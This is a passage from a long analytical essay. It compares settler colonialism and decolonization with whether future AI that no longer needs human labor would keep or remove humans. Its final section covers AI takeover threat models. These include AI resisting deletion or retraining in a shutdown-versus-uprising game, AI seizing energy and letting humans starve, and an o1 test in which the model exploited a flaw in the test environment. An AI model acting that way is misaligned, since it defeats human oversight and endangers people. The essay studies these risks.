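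The Canadian count has since risen. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation had confirmed 4,118 deaths by November 2024, according to The Varsity's *Final report on missing Indigenous children sheds light on systemic erasure* (2024). The center's *Honouring a sacred commitment* (2025) announced another 1,143 names, which would bring the total to about 5,260 if the center has removed no names. The register does not cover day schools, or residential schools outside the legal settlement with survivors.

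These names come from documents and testimony, not from excavations. In 2021 a radar survey at the former Kamloops school found 215 anomalies in the ground, which Azizi Kashi (2026), in *Unearthing the truth about residential schools goes beyond digging up*, describes as potential graves. The evidence for the deaths already on the register does not depend on whether these anomalies are graves.

In Australia, a national inquiry concluded in 1997 that officials had taken between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families between about 1910 and 1970, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The range is wide because records were poor. Officials especially wanted light-skinned children, and one witness quoted in the Commission's *Bringing them Home* said that families smeared children with charcoal and animal fat so that police would see only dark skin from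 a distance. The inquiry did not produce a death toll, but an earlier royal commission into the deaths of 99 Aboriginal people in police custody or prison found that 43 of them had been separated from their families as children.

### The Dawes Act

Reservations were supposed to be the land that Indigenous nations kept, but in 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which let the president divide a reservation into private plots, a process called allotment. The head of a family usually received 160 acres, and other people received less. The government could then buy the remaining land as "surplus" and open it to settlers.

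Suppose a reservation has 200,000 acres and 500 families, and each family receives 160 acres. The families' plots use 80,000 acres, and the other 120,000 become surplus. The nation loses 60 percent of its land even though every family has received a farm. These numbers are invented and leave out people who received smaller plots.

Many families then lost their farms too. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, which prevented the owner from selling it, but a 1906 law let officials end the trust early. Owners then had to pay property tax, and many sold their land, were cheated out of it or lost it for unpaid taxes. When owners kept their land, their heirs inherited shares that became too small to farm.

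Indigenous people held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the 1934 figure at 52 million. Roughly two-thirds of the loss was surplus land. By 1934 the government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations.

Eastern reformers had proposed allotment partly to protect Indigenous people, whom they expected to die out unless they became farmers with legal title to their land. Western settlers supported it because they wanted the land. The reformers' hopes might have been more realistic with adequate government funding, but *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* says the government often spent no more than $10 a person on farming equipment, and that most of the plots were unsuitable for farming. Officials also forced some owners to lease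 their land to outsiders. Money from surplus land did help pay for schools, according to Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land under the Dawes Act of 1887*.

### Farms, dams and mines

Canada and Australia had no law on the scale of the Dawes Act, but they also took back reserved land. Between 1896 and 1911, First Nations on the Canadian prairies gave up about a fifth of their reserve land, often under pressure from officials who wanted it for settlers.

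At Coranderrk, a reserve near Melbourne, Aboriginal residents ran a successful farm and grew prizewinning hops, but neighboring settlers wanted the land. In 1886 the colony of Victoria ordered most people of mixed ancestry under 35 to leave its reserves, and Coranderrk lost many of its best workers. In 1893 the government took half of the land. Like the Cherokee, the residents were productive farmers, but this did not make them useful to the people who wanted their farms.

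Land that nobody had wanted for farming could become valuable for other reasons. In 1957 Queensland gave an aluminum company the right to mine bauxite across most of three Aboriginal reserves on Cape York. Six years later police removed families who had refused to leave the Mapoon mission, and burned their houses. In the early 1950s, the Garrison Dam in North Dakota flooded about 150,000 acres of the Fort Berthold Reservation, including nearly all its good farmland, and forced about four-fifths of the residents to move. The engineers had changed their plans to protect Williston, a mostly white town upstream.

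### Why did governments feed people they didn't need?

Outside northern Australia, governments and employers mostly had little need for the labor of people on reservations. The simplest version of the labor hypothesis implies that they had no reason to keep these people alive.

Feeding people was cheaper than fighting them. A federal official wrote in 1880 that it was "cheaper to educate our wards than make war on them". Carl Schurz, the secretary of the interior, estimated that killing one Indigenous person in war cost nearly a million dollars, while eight years of school cost $1,200. Officials who wanted money for schools had reason to exaggerate, but the Lakota had recently shown how expensive a war could be. The cost of war explains rations on the Plains in the 1870s better than it explains what came later. The United States expanded its boarding schools after the fighting ended in 1890,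 and most Aboriginal people on reserves in southern Australia posed no military threat.

Reformers also objected to killing. As early as 1819, Congress paid missionaries to teach Indigenous people in order to prevent their "final extinction". By the 1880s, reformers had enough influence to make a policy of open extermination politically damaging. But they supported taking children and dividing reservations, because they thought Indigenous people could survive only by giving up their own societies. Wolfe counted such policies as elimination. The reformers' objections to killing did less to prevent deaths from neglect, such as those in Canada's underfunded schools.

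The Indigenous population of the United States was small, and many officials expected it to shrink. In 1900 it was about 0.3 percent of the total population, so a rich country could afford to provide meager rations. The Interior Department estimates that Congress made more than $23.3 billion available for boarding schools and related policies between 1871 and 1969, in 2023 dollars, or only about $235 million a year. This probably overstates the cost of the schools, because the estimate includes some other spending. Indigenous nations had also given up land for much of this support, under treaties that often promised food, schools or money in return.

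But the expectation that people would die out cannot explain why governments kept supporting them after they survived. In Australia, officials looked for another way to make Aboriginal people disappear. A. O. Neville, who ran Aboriginal affairs in Western Australia, asked a national conference in 1937 whether the country would have a million Aboriginal people or absorb them and "eventually forget that there ever were any aborigines in Australia".

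Many reservations were on dry or remote land, so settlers had little to gain by removing the people who lived there. This explains why people could stay, but not why governments fed them. It also fits the loss of reservation land that turned out to have good soil, minerals or a dam site.

I think people survived on reservations and under protection mainly because settlers already had most of the land they wanted. Governments could get more by passing a law, without the expense and scandal of killing anyone. Rations and schools cost less than killing and made resistance harder. Reformers' objections mattered too, because withholding food would have been cheaper still. But people who survived for these reasons had no way to insist on decent treatment, as workers can sometimes do by striking.

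### Recovery

The 2020 United States census counted 3.7 million people who identified only as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 9.7 million including those who also gave another race. About 1.8 million people in Canada identified as Indigenous in 2021, and Australia's Indigenous population was estimated at 984,000. Some of the growth in these populations comes from people who had not previously identified as Indigenous. The broader American figure was 5.2 million in 2010, and births alone could not have nearly doubled it in ten years.

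Political recovery depended on what governments had failed to destroy. Many nations still had leaders, family networks and some land where their members lived together. Reservations had confined people, but they had also kept communities in one place. Boarding schools unintentionally made it easier for people from different nations to organize by giving them a shared language. The Haskell Institute in Kansas, for example, mixed children from 31 nations so that they would have to speak English. Former boarding school students helped found the Society of American Indians, a national rights group, in 1911.

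The Nisga'a of British Columbia show how long such organization could last. They formed a land committee in 1890 to press their claim to the Nass Valley. From 1927 to 1951 Canada banned raising money for such claims without official permission. The Nisga'a resumed their campaign afterward, and in 1973 a case they brought led the Supreme Court of Canada to accept that Indigenous title could exist without a treaty. A treaty that took effect in 2000 gave them self-government and about 2,000 square kilometers, less than a tenth of what they had claimed.

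In the United States, the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and supported tribal governments. Congress reversed this policy in the 1950s and stopped recognizing more than 100 tribes and bands. The Menominee of Wisconsin, who lost recognition in 1961, organized and got it back in 1973. Since 1975, tribes have been able to take over many federal services, and they now run their own courts, police and schools. But Congress can still override tribal governments, and the federal government holds only about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, not much more than they had left in 1934.

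Australia's Indigenous peoples began with fewer legal protections because they had no treaties to enforce. They have regained a great deal of land, mostly in the north and center, but in 2023 voters rejected a proposal to create an Indigenous body to advise Parliament.

Child removal has also continued in another form. In 1978 Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act to keep state agencies from placing so many Indigenous children with outsiders, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. In Australia in 2024, 50 of every 1,000 Indigenous children were living in out-of-home care, compared with 4.6 of every 1,000 other children, according to the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Performance Framework. Almost two-thirds of the Indigenous children in care were with relatives or Indigenous caregivers, which was seldom true under the protection boards. But Indigenous children now make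 up one in three children in care, up from one in five in 1997, according to SNAICC, an Indigenous children's organization.

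## Why did settler colonies last when extractive colonies became independent?

India became independent in 1947, Indonesia in 1949 and most of Africa by the mid-1970s. In nearly all of these countries, the people whom Europeans had ruled took over the government. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also became independent, but settlers took over their governments, and native peoples remained minorities governed by others.

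The figures below for the four African colonies rely on Mosley's data, and the others are rough figures from censuses.

| | Native share of population | Who took over the state |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1931 | over 99% | Native majority, 1947 |
| Indonesia, 1930 | 97% | Native majority, 1949 |
| Kenya, 1960 | 96% | Native majority, 1963 |
| Southern Rhodesia, 1960 | 92% | Native majority, 1980 |
| Algeria, 1960 | 88% | Native majority, 1962 |
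| South Africa, 1960 | 68% | Native majority, 1994 |
| New Zealand, 1961 | 7% | Settlers |
| Canada, 1961 | 1% | Settlers |
| Australia, 1961 | 1% | Settlers |
| United States, 1960 | 0.3% | Settlers |

Settler rule ended in Algeria, Libya and South Africa, the only places in University of Zurich data on Africa and Asia where colonizers made up more than 10 percent of the population.

### What a majority could do

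A few foreigners could govern a large population only if many local people worked for them. In the 1940s, about 1,000 senior civil servants ran British India, and roughly half of them were Indian. More than 2 million Indians served in the army during the Second World War. In February 1946, some 20,000 Indian sailors mutinied. Britain had already decided to negotiate independence, but it could not have held India for long if Indian soldiers had stopped obeying orders. In the United States, by contrast, the railways, courts and army would have kept running even if every Indigenous person had gone on strike that year.

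Settlers also had more to lose than colonial officials, who could go home and collect a pension. Marx describes decolonization as a threat to the existence of Africa's settler minorities, which armed themselves more heavily as they lost influence over the metropole. Settler majorities did not face this threat because their colonies had become sovereign states, so no distant government could decide to withdraw.

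But native majorities did not always take power at independence. Even where the state depended on their labor, they had little power over it until they could organize. When Peru broke away from Spain in the 1820s, about three-fifths of its people were Indigenous, and the new state still depended on their labor and tribute, but descendants of Spanish colonists took power. Spain had crushed a huge Andean rebellion forty years earlier, and the Indigenous majority had no unions or mass parties. Literacy rules kept many Indigenous Peruvians from voting until 1980.

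### The salt water rule

The UN General Assembly (1960) declared that "all peoples have the right to self-determination" and called for an immediate transfer of power in territories that were not yet independent. It also condemned attempts to break up a country's territory, so if an Indigenous nation cited the right to self-determination, the settler state around it could cite the same resolution in reply.

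The next day the Assembly adopted a test for which territories counted as colonies. Under the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960), a government normally had to report to the UN on any territory that was "geographically separate" from it and ethnically or culturally distinct. The Assembly also listed nine Portuguese territories, including Angola and Mozambique, although Portugal called them provinces, so a government could no longer avoid reporting by renaming its colonies. The test became known as the salt water rule because in practice it covered only lands overseas, which meant that governments did not have to report on territory they had gained by expanding over land.

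Colonial powers had complained about this for years. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* quotes the British official Hilton Poynton, who objected in 1947 that critics praised expansion over land and condemned expansion over sea. Belgium argued that the UN should also protect native peoples inside independent countries, a position known as the Belgian Thesis. Belgium wanted to shield its rule in the Congo from criticism, but the inconsistency it pointed out was real.

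Guam, an American island in the Pacific, was one of 17 territories still on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories in 2017, according to Cultural Survival's *Self-Determined Nation*. Its Chamorro people can therefore ask the UN for a choice about independence, which the UN has never offered the Lakota. This difference can look arbitrary because the United States governs both peoples.

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration recognizing Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, by 144 votes to 4. According to E-International Relations, the four opponents were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and all had endorsed it by the end of 2010. By then they had less to fear from the declaration, because it also protects the territory of existing states and in practice supports self-government within a country.

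The salt water rule probably did not cause settler colonies to outlast extractive ones. India and Indonesia became independent before the rule existed, and by 1960 the Indigenous nations of North America and Australia were too small to force a government out. But the rule did deny those nations a source of outside pressure that helped colonized peoples elsewhere.

### Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia

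Algeria had about a million settlers in 1954, when the National Liberation Front began a war for independence. In January 1957 the Front called an eight-day general strike. French soldiers broke it in Algiers by tearing open shop fronts and forcing workers back to their jobs. By 1960 a French army of more than 400,000 had badly weakened the guerrillas, but it could not end the war. President Charles de Gaulle, who had come to power in 1958 with the support of settlers and army officers, said in 1961 that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. France agreed to independence in March 1962, and most of the settlers fled to France within months.

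Britain also won most of the fighting in Kenya and then gave up the colony. Its troops had largely defeated the Mau Mau rebels by 1956, after killing more than 10,000 people and detaining tens of thousands. The campaign cost about £55 million. Kenya's settlers had influence in London but, as Marx notes, Britain had never given them a parliament of their own, so they had no government that could break away. In 1960 Britain accepted that Africans would govern, and it later helped fund Kenya's purchase of about a million acres from departing settlers.

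Southern Rhodesia's settlers did have their own government, and in 1965 it declared independence to prevent majority rule, much as American colonists had once broken with Britain to govern themselves. The settler state lasted fourteen years. The UN imposed sanctions, but South Africa and Portugal helped Rhodesia evade them. Then Portuguese officers, tired of fighting colonial wars, overthrew their own government in 1974. After Mozambique became independent the next year, guerrillas had bases along Rhodesia's eastern border, and the settlers soon lost their route to the sea. South Africa began pressing them to reach a settlement. White men had to spend more and more time in the army, many families emigrated, and the government gave in at the end of 1979.

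The economies of Algeria, Kenya and Rhodesia all needed African workers, but war did more than strikes to end settler rule. In Algeria and Kenya, taxpayers in Europe paid for most of the fighting and got little from it, so their governments had good reason to stop. Rhodesia's settlers had to fight for themselves, and there were too few of them.

### Strikes in South Africa

South Africa is harder to explain. It had been independent of Britain for decades, its settlers were a larger share of the population than in the other three colonies, and guerrillas never came close to defeating its army.

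In early 1973, tens of thousands of Black workers in and around Durban went on strike for higher pay, although they had almost no legal right to strike. From 1979 the government let Black unions register, partly to bring them under control. The unions grew quickly, and in 1985 many of them joined to form the Congress of South African Trade Unions. Meanwhile, protests had spread through the townships, the segregated districts where Black city dwellers lived.

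The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), argues that this unrest changed what employers wanted. For decades they had relied on the state to hold down wages and control where Black people could live. The government could contain the unrest by force but could not end it, and eventually continuing cost more than a settlement would. Because employers and workers needed each other to earn a living, both would gain if the strikes, boycotts and sanctions stopped.

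*Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (Wood, 2001), the Spanish version of an article comparing South Africa with El Salvador, gives evidence from investment and interviews. Private investment in South Africa fell during a long period of growing unrest that included the Durban strikes, the Soweto uprising of 1976 and the township revolt of 1984–87. The main exception was a brief rise around 1980, when the price of gold jumped. The currency lost 34 percent of its value between 1983 and 1985, which made imported machinery more expensive. Large companies such as Anglo American could not escape by moving money between industries, because they already owned businesses in most of them.

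A mining executive told Wood that a 1987 gold miners' strike had cost the companies $150 million. The companies won that strike after firing tens of thousands of miners. An official of the Chamber of Mines, which in 1944 had praised migrant labor for keeping wages low, said that in the most troubled areas barricades often kept a fifth of the workers from arriving. Other businesspeople said that workers who could not vote were using the workplace to make political demands, so better pay alone would not bring peace.

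Employers began to pressure the government. In January 1985 the main business organizations, including those of the Afrikaners (white South Africans of mostly Dutch descent), called for common citizenship and an end to the pass laws. That September, executives of some of the largest companies went to Zambia to meet leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), which the government had banned in 1960. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban in 1990 and released Nelson Mandela, and the ANC won the first election open to all adults in 1994.

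### Was it the strikes?

Wood cites a statistical analysis by Heintz, which found that political instability explained most of the fall in investment between 1971 and 1992. But Heintz's measure of instability combined strikes with political arrests. Fedderke and colleagues used a measure that left out strikes and still found that unrest affected the flow of money into and out of the country. Unrest clearly hurt the economy, but these studies cannot show how much of the damage came from workers. Wood's interviews with executives are better evidence on that point, although they took place after apartheid had ended, when executives had reason to present themselves as early reformers.

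Foreign sanctions also hurt employers. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and South Africa had to suspend repayments on much of its debt. Wood regards sanctions as largely a response to events inside the country, and she cites a study that found they increased as more Black workers went on strike. Even so, the sanctions mattered, because South Africa could have held out longer if the banks had kept lending.

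The end of the Cold War helps explain why de Klerk acted when he did. As Soviet power collapsed, white hardliners could argue less convincingly that the ANC would bring in communism. But the Cold War's end cannot explain why employers changed their minds, because the executives had gone to Zambia four years before the Berlin Wall fell.

White South Africans' share of the population also fell, from 19 percent in 1960 to about 13 percent in the early 1990s. They were too few to fill all the skilled jobs in a growing economy. Their shrinking share left the government more outnumbered and employers more dependent on Black workers.

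### Labor or numbers?

The effects of labor dependence and population share are hard to separate, partly because labor dependence can affect population share. Settlers who needed native workers had a reason to leave a native majority in place, though in much of Africa they could not have replaced it anyway. Comparing only colonies with similar native shares would miss this effect.

In a few places, a group's political power did not match the colony's need for its labor. Britain had little use for Tswana labor, yet the Tswana majority took power in Botswana when it became independent in 1966. In Fiji, the sugar industry depended on the labor of people of Indian descent, who were about half the population at independence in 1970. Indigenous Fijians were a little over 40 percent, but they had kept most of the land and made up most of the army, and one of their chiefs became the first prime minister.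 In 1987 voters of Indian descent helped elect a different government, and the army overthrew it within weeks.

New Caledonia, which France still rules, suggests how much the Indigenous share of the population matters to whether a colony becomes independent. The Indigenous Kanak were about half the population in the 1960s. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that large-scale immigration could keep nationalist demands in check. By 2019 the Kanak made up about two-fifths of the population. Voters rejected independence in three referendums between 2018 and 2021, though most supporters of independence boycotted the last one.

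Labor dependence seems to have had some effect of its own in South Africa. Africans had been a large majority throughout white rule, but employers turned against apartheid only after Black workers had organized. Strikes made it costly to keep denying Black South Africans the vote, and because they were the majority, the vote gave them control of the government. White South Africans kept most of their property under the settlement that ended apartheid.

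Where settlers were the majority, they could give Indigenous people the vote without giving up power. Australia let all Aboriginal adults vote in national elections from 1962. The Gurindji strike, which began in 1966, helped win back some land, but Aboriginal voters were far too few to take over the government.

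## Would AI that did not need human labor keep humans or remove them?

AI still depends on human workers, as South Africa's mines did. People make the chips, build the power plants and wire the data centers, and in late 2026 there were too few of them. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that electricians in Abilene, Texas, were leaving for data center sites that paid at least three times as much. It also cites a builders' association's estimate that American construction as a whole needed 349,000 workers that year. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that where data center construction was booming, skilled tradespeople's pay was growing faster than in homebuilding.

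AI has taken over much of the work that people do at computers. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September 2026. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. For now, an AI company could replace its programmers more easily than its electricians.

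Labor-independent AI, which could use machines to maintain and expand itself without human work, does not exist yet. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects it "more likely than not within 10 years", while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that unlikely. Cotra points out that AI would probably have to reach this stage before it could kill everyone and keep running. She also suggests watching for earlier signs, such as how few people could keep AI running and whether they would need their own expertise or could just follow its instructions.

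### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect many people to move into manual work before robots replace them. In this first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and tell them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the average worker's output. Running every firm about as well as the best ones might triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. They round the total to about ten times today's physical output.

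An economy like this would resemble an extractive colony, since whoever controlled the AI would depend on the labor of a large population. But the dependence might not last long. In the second stage, robots build more robots. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that fully automated factories could double the number in about a year, even without better physical technology. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In a third stage, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks.

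Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated a similar speed by a different method. He used American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and asked how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. He calculated that it would double roughly every year, or in less than two years allowing for construction delays. Robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and ran around the clock would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

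Binder calculates that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move into the remaining one, so output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. Workers doing an indispensable task could in principle stop the whole economy by going on strike, but employers could easily replace them because most of the old workforce would be looking for jobs.

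Both estimates assume that AI will learn to do all the mental work people do, and that governments will let it run factories. Binder thinks regulation would slow this down but probably not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbors.

### Why trade might not protect people

Many people expect even very capable AI to go on trading with humans because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the principle but thinks people misapply it. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, uses two imaginary countries:

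| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, each ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves time even for Freedonia, which is faster at making both.

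The example assumes that Sylvania will still be there whatever Freedonia does. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land, and the extra land would save it three hours on every batch of food, it would do better to take the land than to trade, which saves only one hour, unless the losses from conquest outweighed the extra savings. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than ignoring each other, but leaves out the option of conquest. Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans, whose labor "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The same comparison would lead a conqueror to keep farmers and remove hunters.

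The principle also leaves out the cost of staying alive. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, finds that people can stay worth hiring if their wages fall far enough to compete with the cost of computing, but those wages must at least match what they could get elsewhere. When AI in the model merely matches the average person, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' wages from 2.41 to 1.30, although nobody loses a job. If a robot can do a day's work for $4 and a person needs $10 a day to live, an employer who cares only about cost will never pay the person enough to live on.

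Machines displaced horses in much this way. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The animals could pull a plow as well as before, but tractors and trucks did the work more cheaply, and growing their feed had taken up about a quarter of American cropland. Farmers bred fewer of them and sold many for slaughter. Most American horses today are kept because people enjoy riding or owning them.

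Yudkowsky disputes the hope that AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that being able to spare something is not a reason to give it up. The billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, could easily send every reader $77 but doesn't. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which is the same share as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. A superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth.

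Yudkowsky argues that AI would keep collecting energy after it had enough because companies train it to be persistent, since persistent AI solves harder problems and makes more money. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into another computer, but that computer had failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test system to start a new copy of that computer that gave it the answer. This shows how hard AI may work on a task, but not that it would seek unlimited resources once the task was done.

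Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, adds a motive besides land. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a dangerous rival to the first. Removing people might be easier than watching them forever, so even those whose land was worthless might be in danger.

### Losing power without a war

People could also lose control of the economy without any AI attacking them. In 2020, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed the economic displacement of humans and people's growing dependence on machines to think for them among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe.

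Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, later developed this idea in more detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI did the work, those incentives would weaken. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and companies that profited from automation could use their money to influence the laws that might restrain them.

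They distinguish two ways this could end. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In an invented example, a family earns 100 and spends 30 on food, housing and heat. Growth doubles its income to 200, but competition for land and energy raises the cost of those necessities tenfold, to 300. The family can no longer afford them, even if every manufactured product has become almost free.

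This could happen without misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users do not want. Most people could become poorer and less powerful even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system obey its designers would not be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. Governments that rely on oil income often neglect their citizens because they receive the money whether or not people are healthy, educated or content. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. Binder agrees that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." In Esteban and colleagues' model, a government in that position would also have more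 to gain from mass killing.

Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government saves much of the income for the public. Perhaps countries with strong institutions could share the income from AI in the same way. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so we cannot learn from it how a democracy would fare if it needed neither their work nor their taxes.

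### Would peace pay better than conquest?

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, replied in 2023 that we would if we could talk to them. She estimated that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so they might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, less than a human cleaner would charge. They could also clean inside pipes. We can't hire them because we have no way to explain the job or agree on the pay, whereas AI can already tell people what it wants.

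Ants can do some things that people can't, but Grace accepts that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Being useful also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Beekeepers benefit from bees' work, yet they take the honey and often replace it with cheap syrup.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argues more generally that trading and obeying the law usually takes fewer resources than conquest, even for the stronger side. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, and many separate AI systems would need laws to protect them from one another. They might hesitate to seize human property if doing so made their own less secure. This safeguard is probably weaker than it looks, because colonizers who respected one another's deeds still treated Australia as terra nullius, land belonging to no one. Conquest also uses resources only once, while the conqueror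 can keep the land forever, so trade has to be worth more than the land year after year.

The most detailed case for peace comes from a law professor and a philosopher. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the law as it is now, under which a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. An AI with goals its owner dislikes therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to shut it down before it can. Salib and Goldstein count both shutting down an AI and an AI uprising as attacks:

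| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

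A treaty would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Suppose each side gains 3 from every deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI the right to copy itself freely, improve its own abilities or keep secrets, since any of these could make it a greater threat.

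The result depends heavily on how patient both sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave patience out and write that including it would generally just mean more deals. But if each deal is worth 1 percent less to the AI than the one before, because it comes later, even an endless series of deals is worth only 300 in total. The series would be worth more than the 5,000 from an attack only if the decline per deal were less than 0.06 percent. That might be realistic if AI made thousands of deals a day. But AI that could double whatever it seized within a year would have a strong reason to seize it now, unless its gains from trade were growing just as fast.

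Peace also depends on trust. Even when both sides would gain more by trading, each should attack first if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights to AI would show that people intended to keep the peace. They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. One study found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries. But Hindus and Muslims still had things to sell each other, and neither group was vastly stronger.

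Even if AI preferred peace, the terms could be bad for people, because the side more likely to win a war can demand more, as in Anderson and McChesney's raid-or-trade model. Suppose the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of all resources. It can then expect to get about 98 percent of the resources by fighting, so people could keep at most about 2 percent under a peace deal.

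### What would people have to sell?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their plan would fail if people had nothing left to offer AI. At first, people could sell resources, since they own the land, mines and computers. But they can sell each thing only once, so peace would eventually have to depend on human labor.

Whether an AI would trade for that labor depends on which resources it lacks. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it might hire people to look after its servers so that it can use its chips for mathematics. In return, it could give them energy or medical discoveries, which it would have in abundance. But if energy is scarce, people use up what the AI needs most. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then do better to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark."

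They think that very powerful AI would probably solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, but still need chips. It seems at least as likely that energy would stay scarce and chips would not. Automated factories could make as many chips as they had energy and materials for, but they couldn't make more land or sunlight. In the long run, then, the scarcest resources may be ones that people also need.

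People might sell their judgment for a while. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that they could check AI's work and take responsibility for mistakes. But it also warns that AI is getting better at checking, and it calls one of people's remaining advantages "strictly provisional". People may also prefer human singers or babysitters to machines. These jobs could let people earn money from one another, but they would not give AI a reason to keep anyone alive.

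People who own property can have an income without working. If people kept 1 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as everyone on Earth owns today. Most people own very little, so governments would have to share this wealth. But property is worth something only if someone enforces the owner's claim. If AI ran the police, the courts and the army, human ownership would depend on whether AI respected it.

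### Would a little concern for humans be enough?

Misaligned AI might still care about people slightly. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions, thinks this could be enough for many people to survive, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Yudkowsky calculates that sustaining everyone on Earth would take 800 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of one percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. He and Christiano disagree about whether misaligned AI would care about people at all. AI learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it might pick up some respect for people, or it might only learn to imitate that respect.

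Sparing people would require AI to give up more at first, when it could reach few resources beyond Earth's. Davidson and Hadshar think that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. An economy that doubled every year would reach the lower figure in ten years. If nuclear reactors supplied that energy, they would release about a sixth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by ten degrees Celsius or more. AI that expanded this quickly could therefore kill most people without meaning to. To keep them alive, it would have to slow down, move its industry into space or build shelters.

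AI that cared slightly about humans might also preserve them in a way most people would not want. Soares suspects that if AI cared about anything like humans, it would probably care about a distorted version of them. People who like wolves have bred them into pugs, and AI might likewise change humans to suit its tastes, or keep only a few thousand of them.

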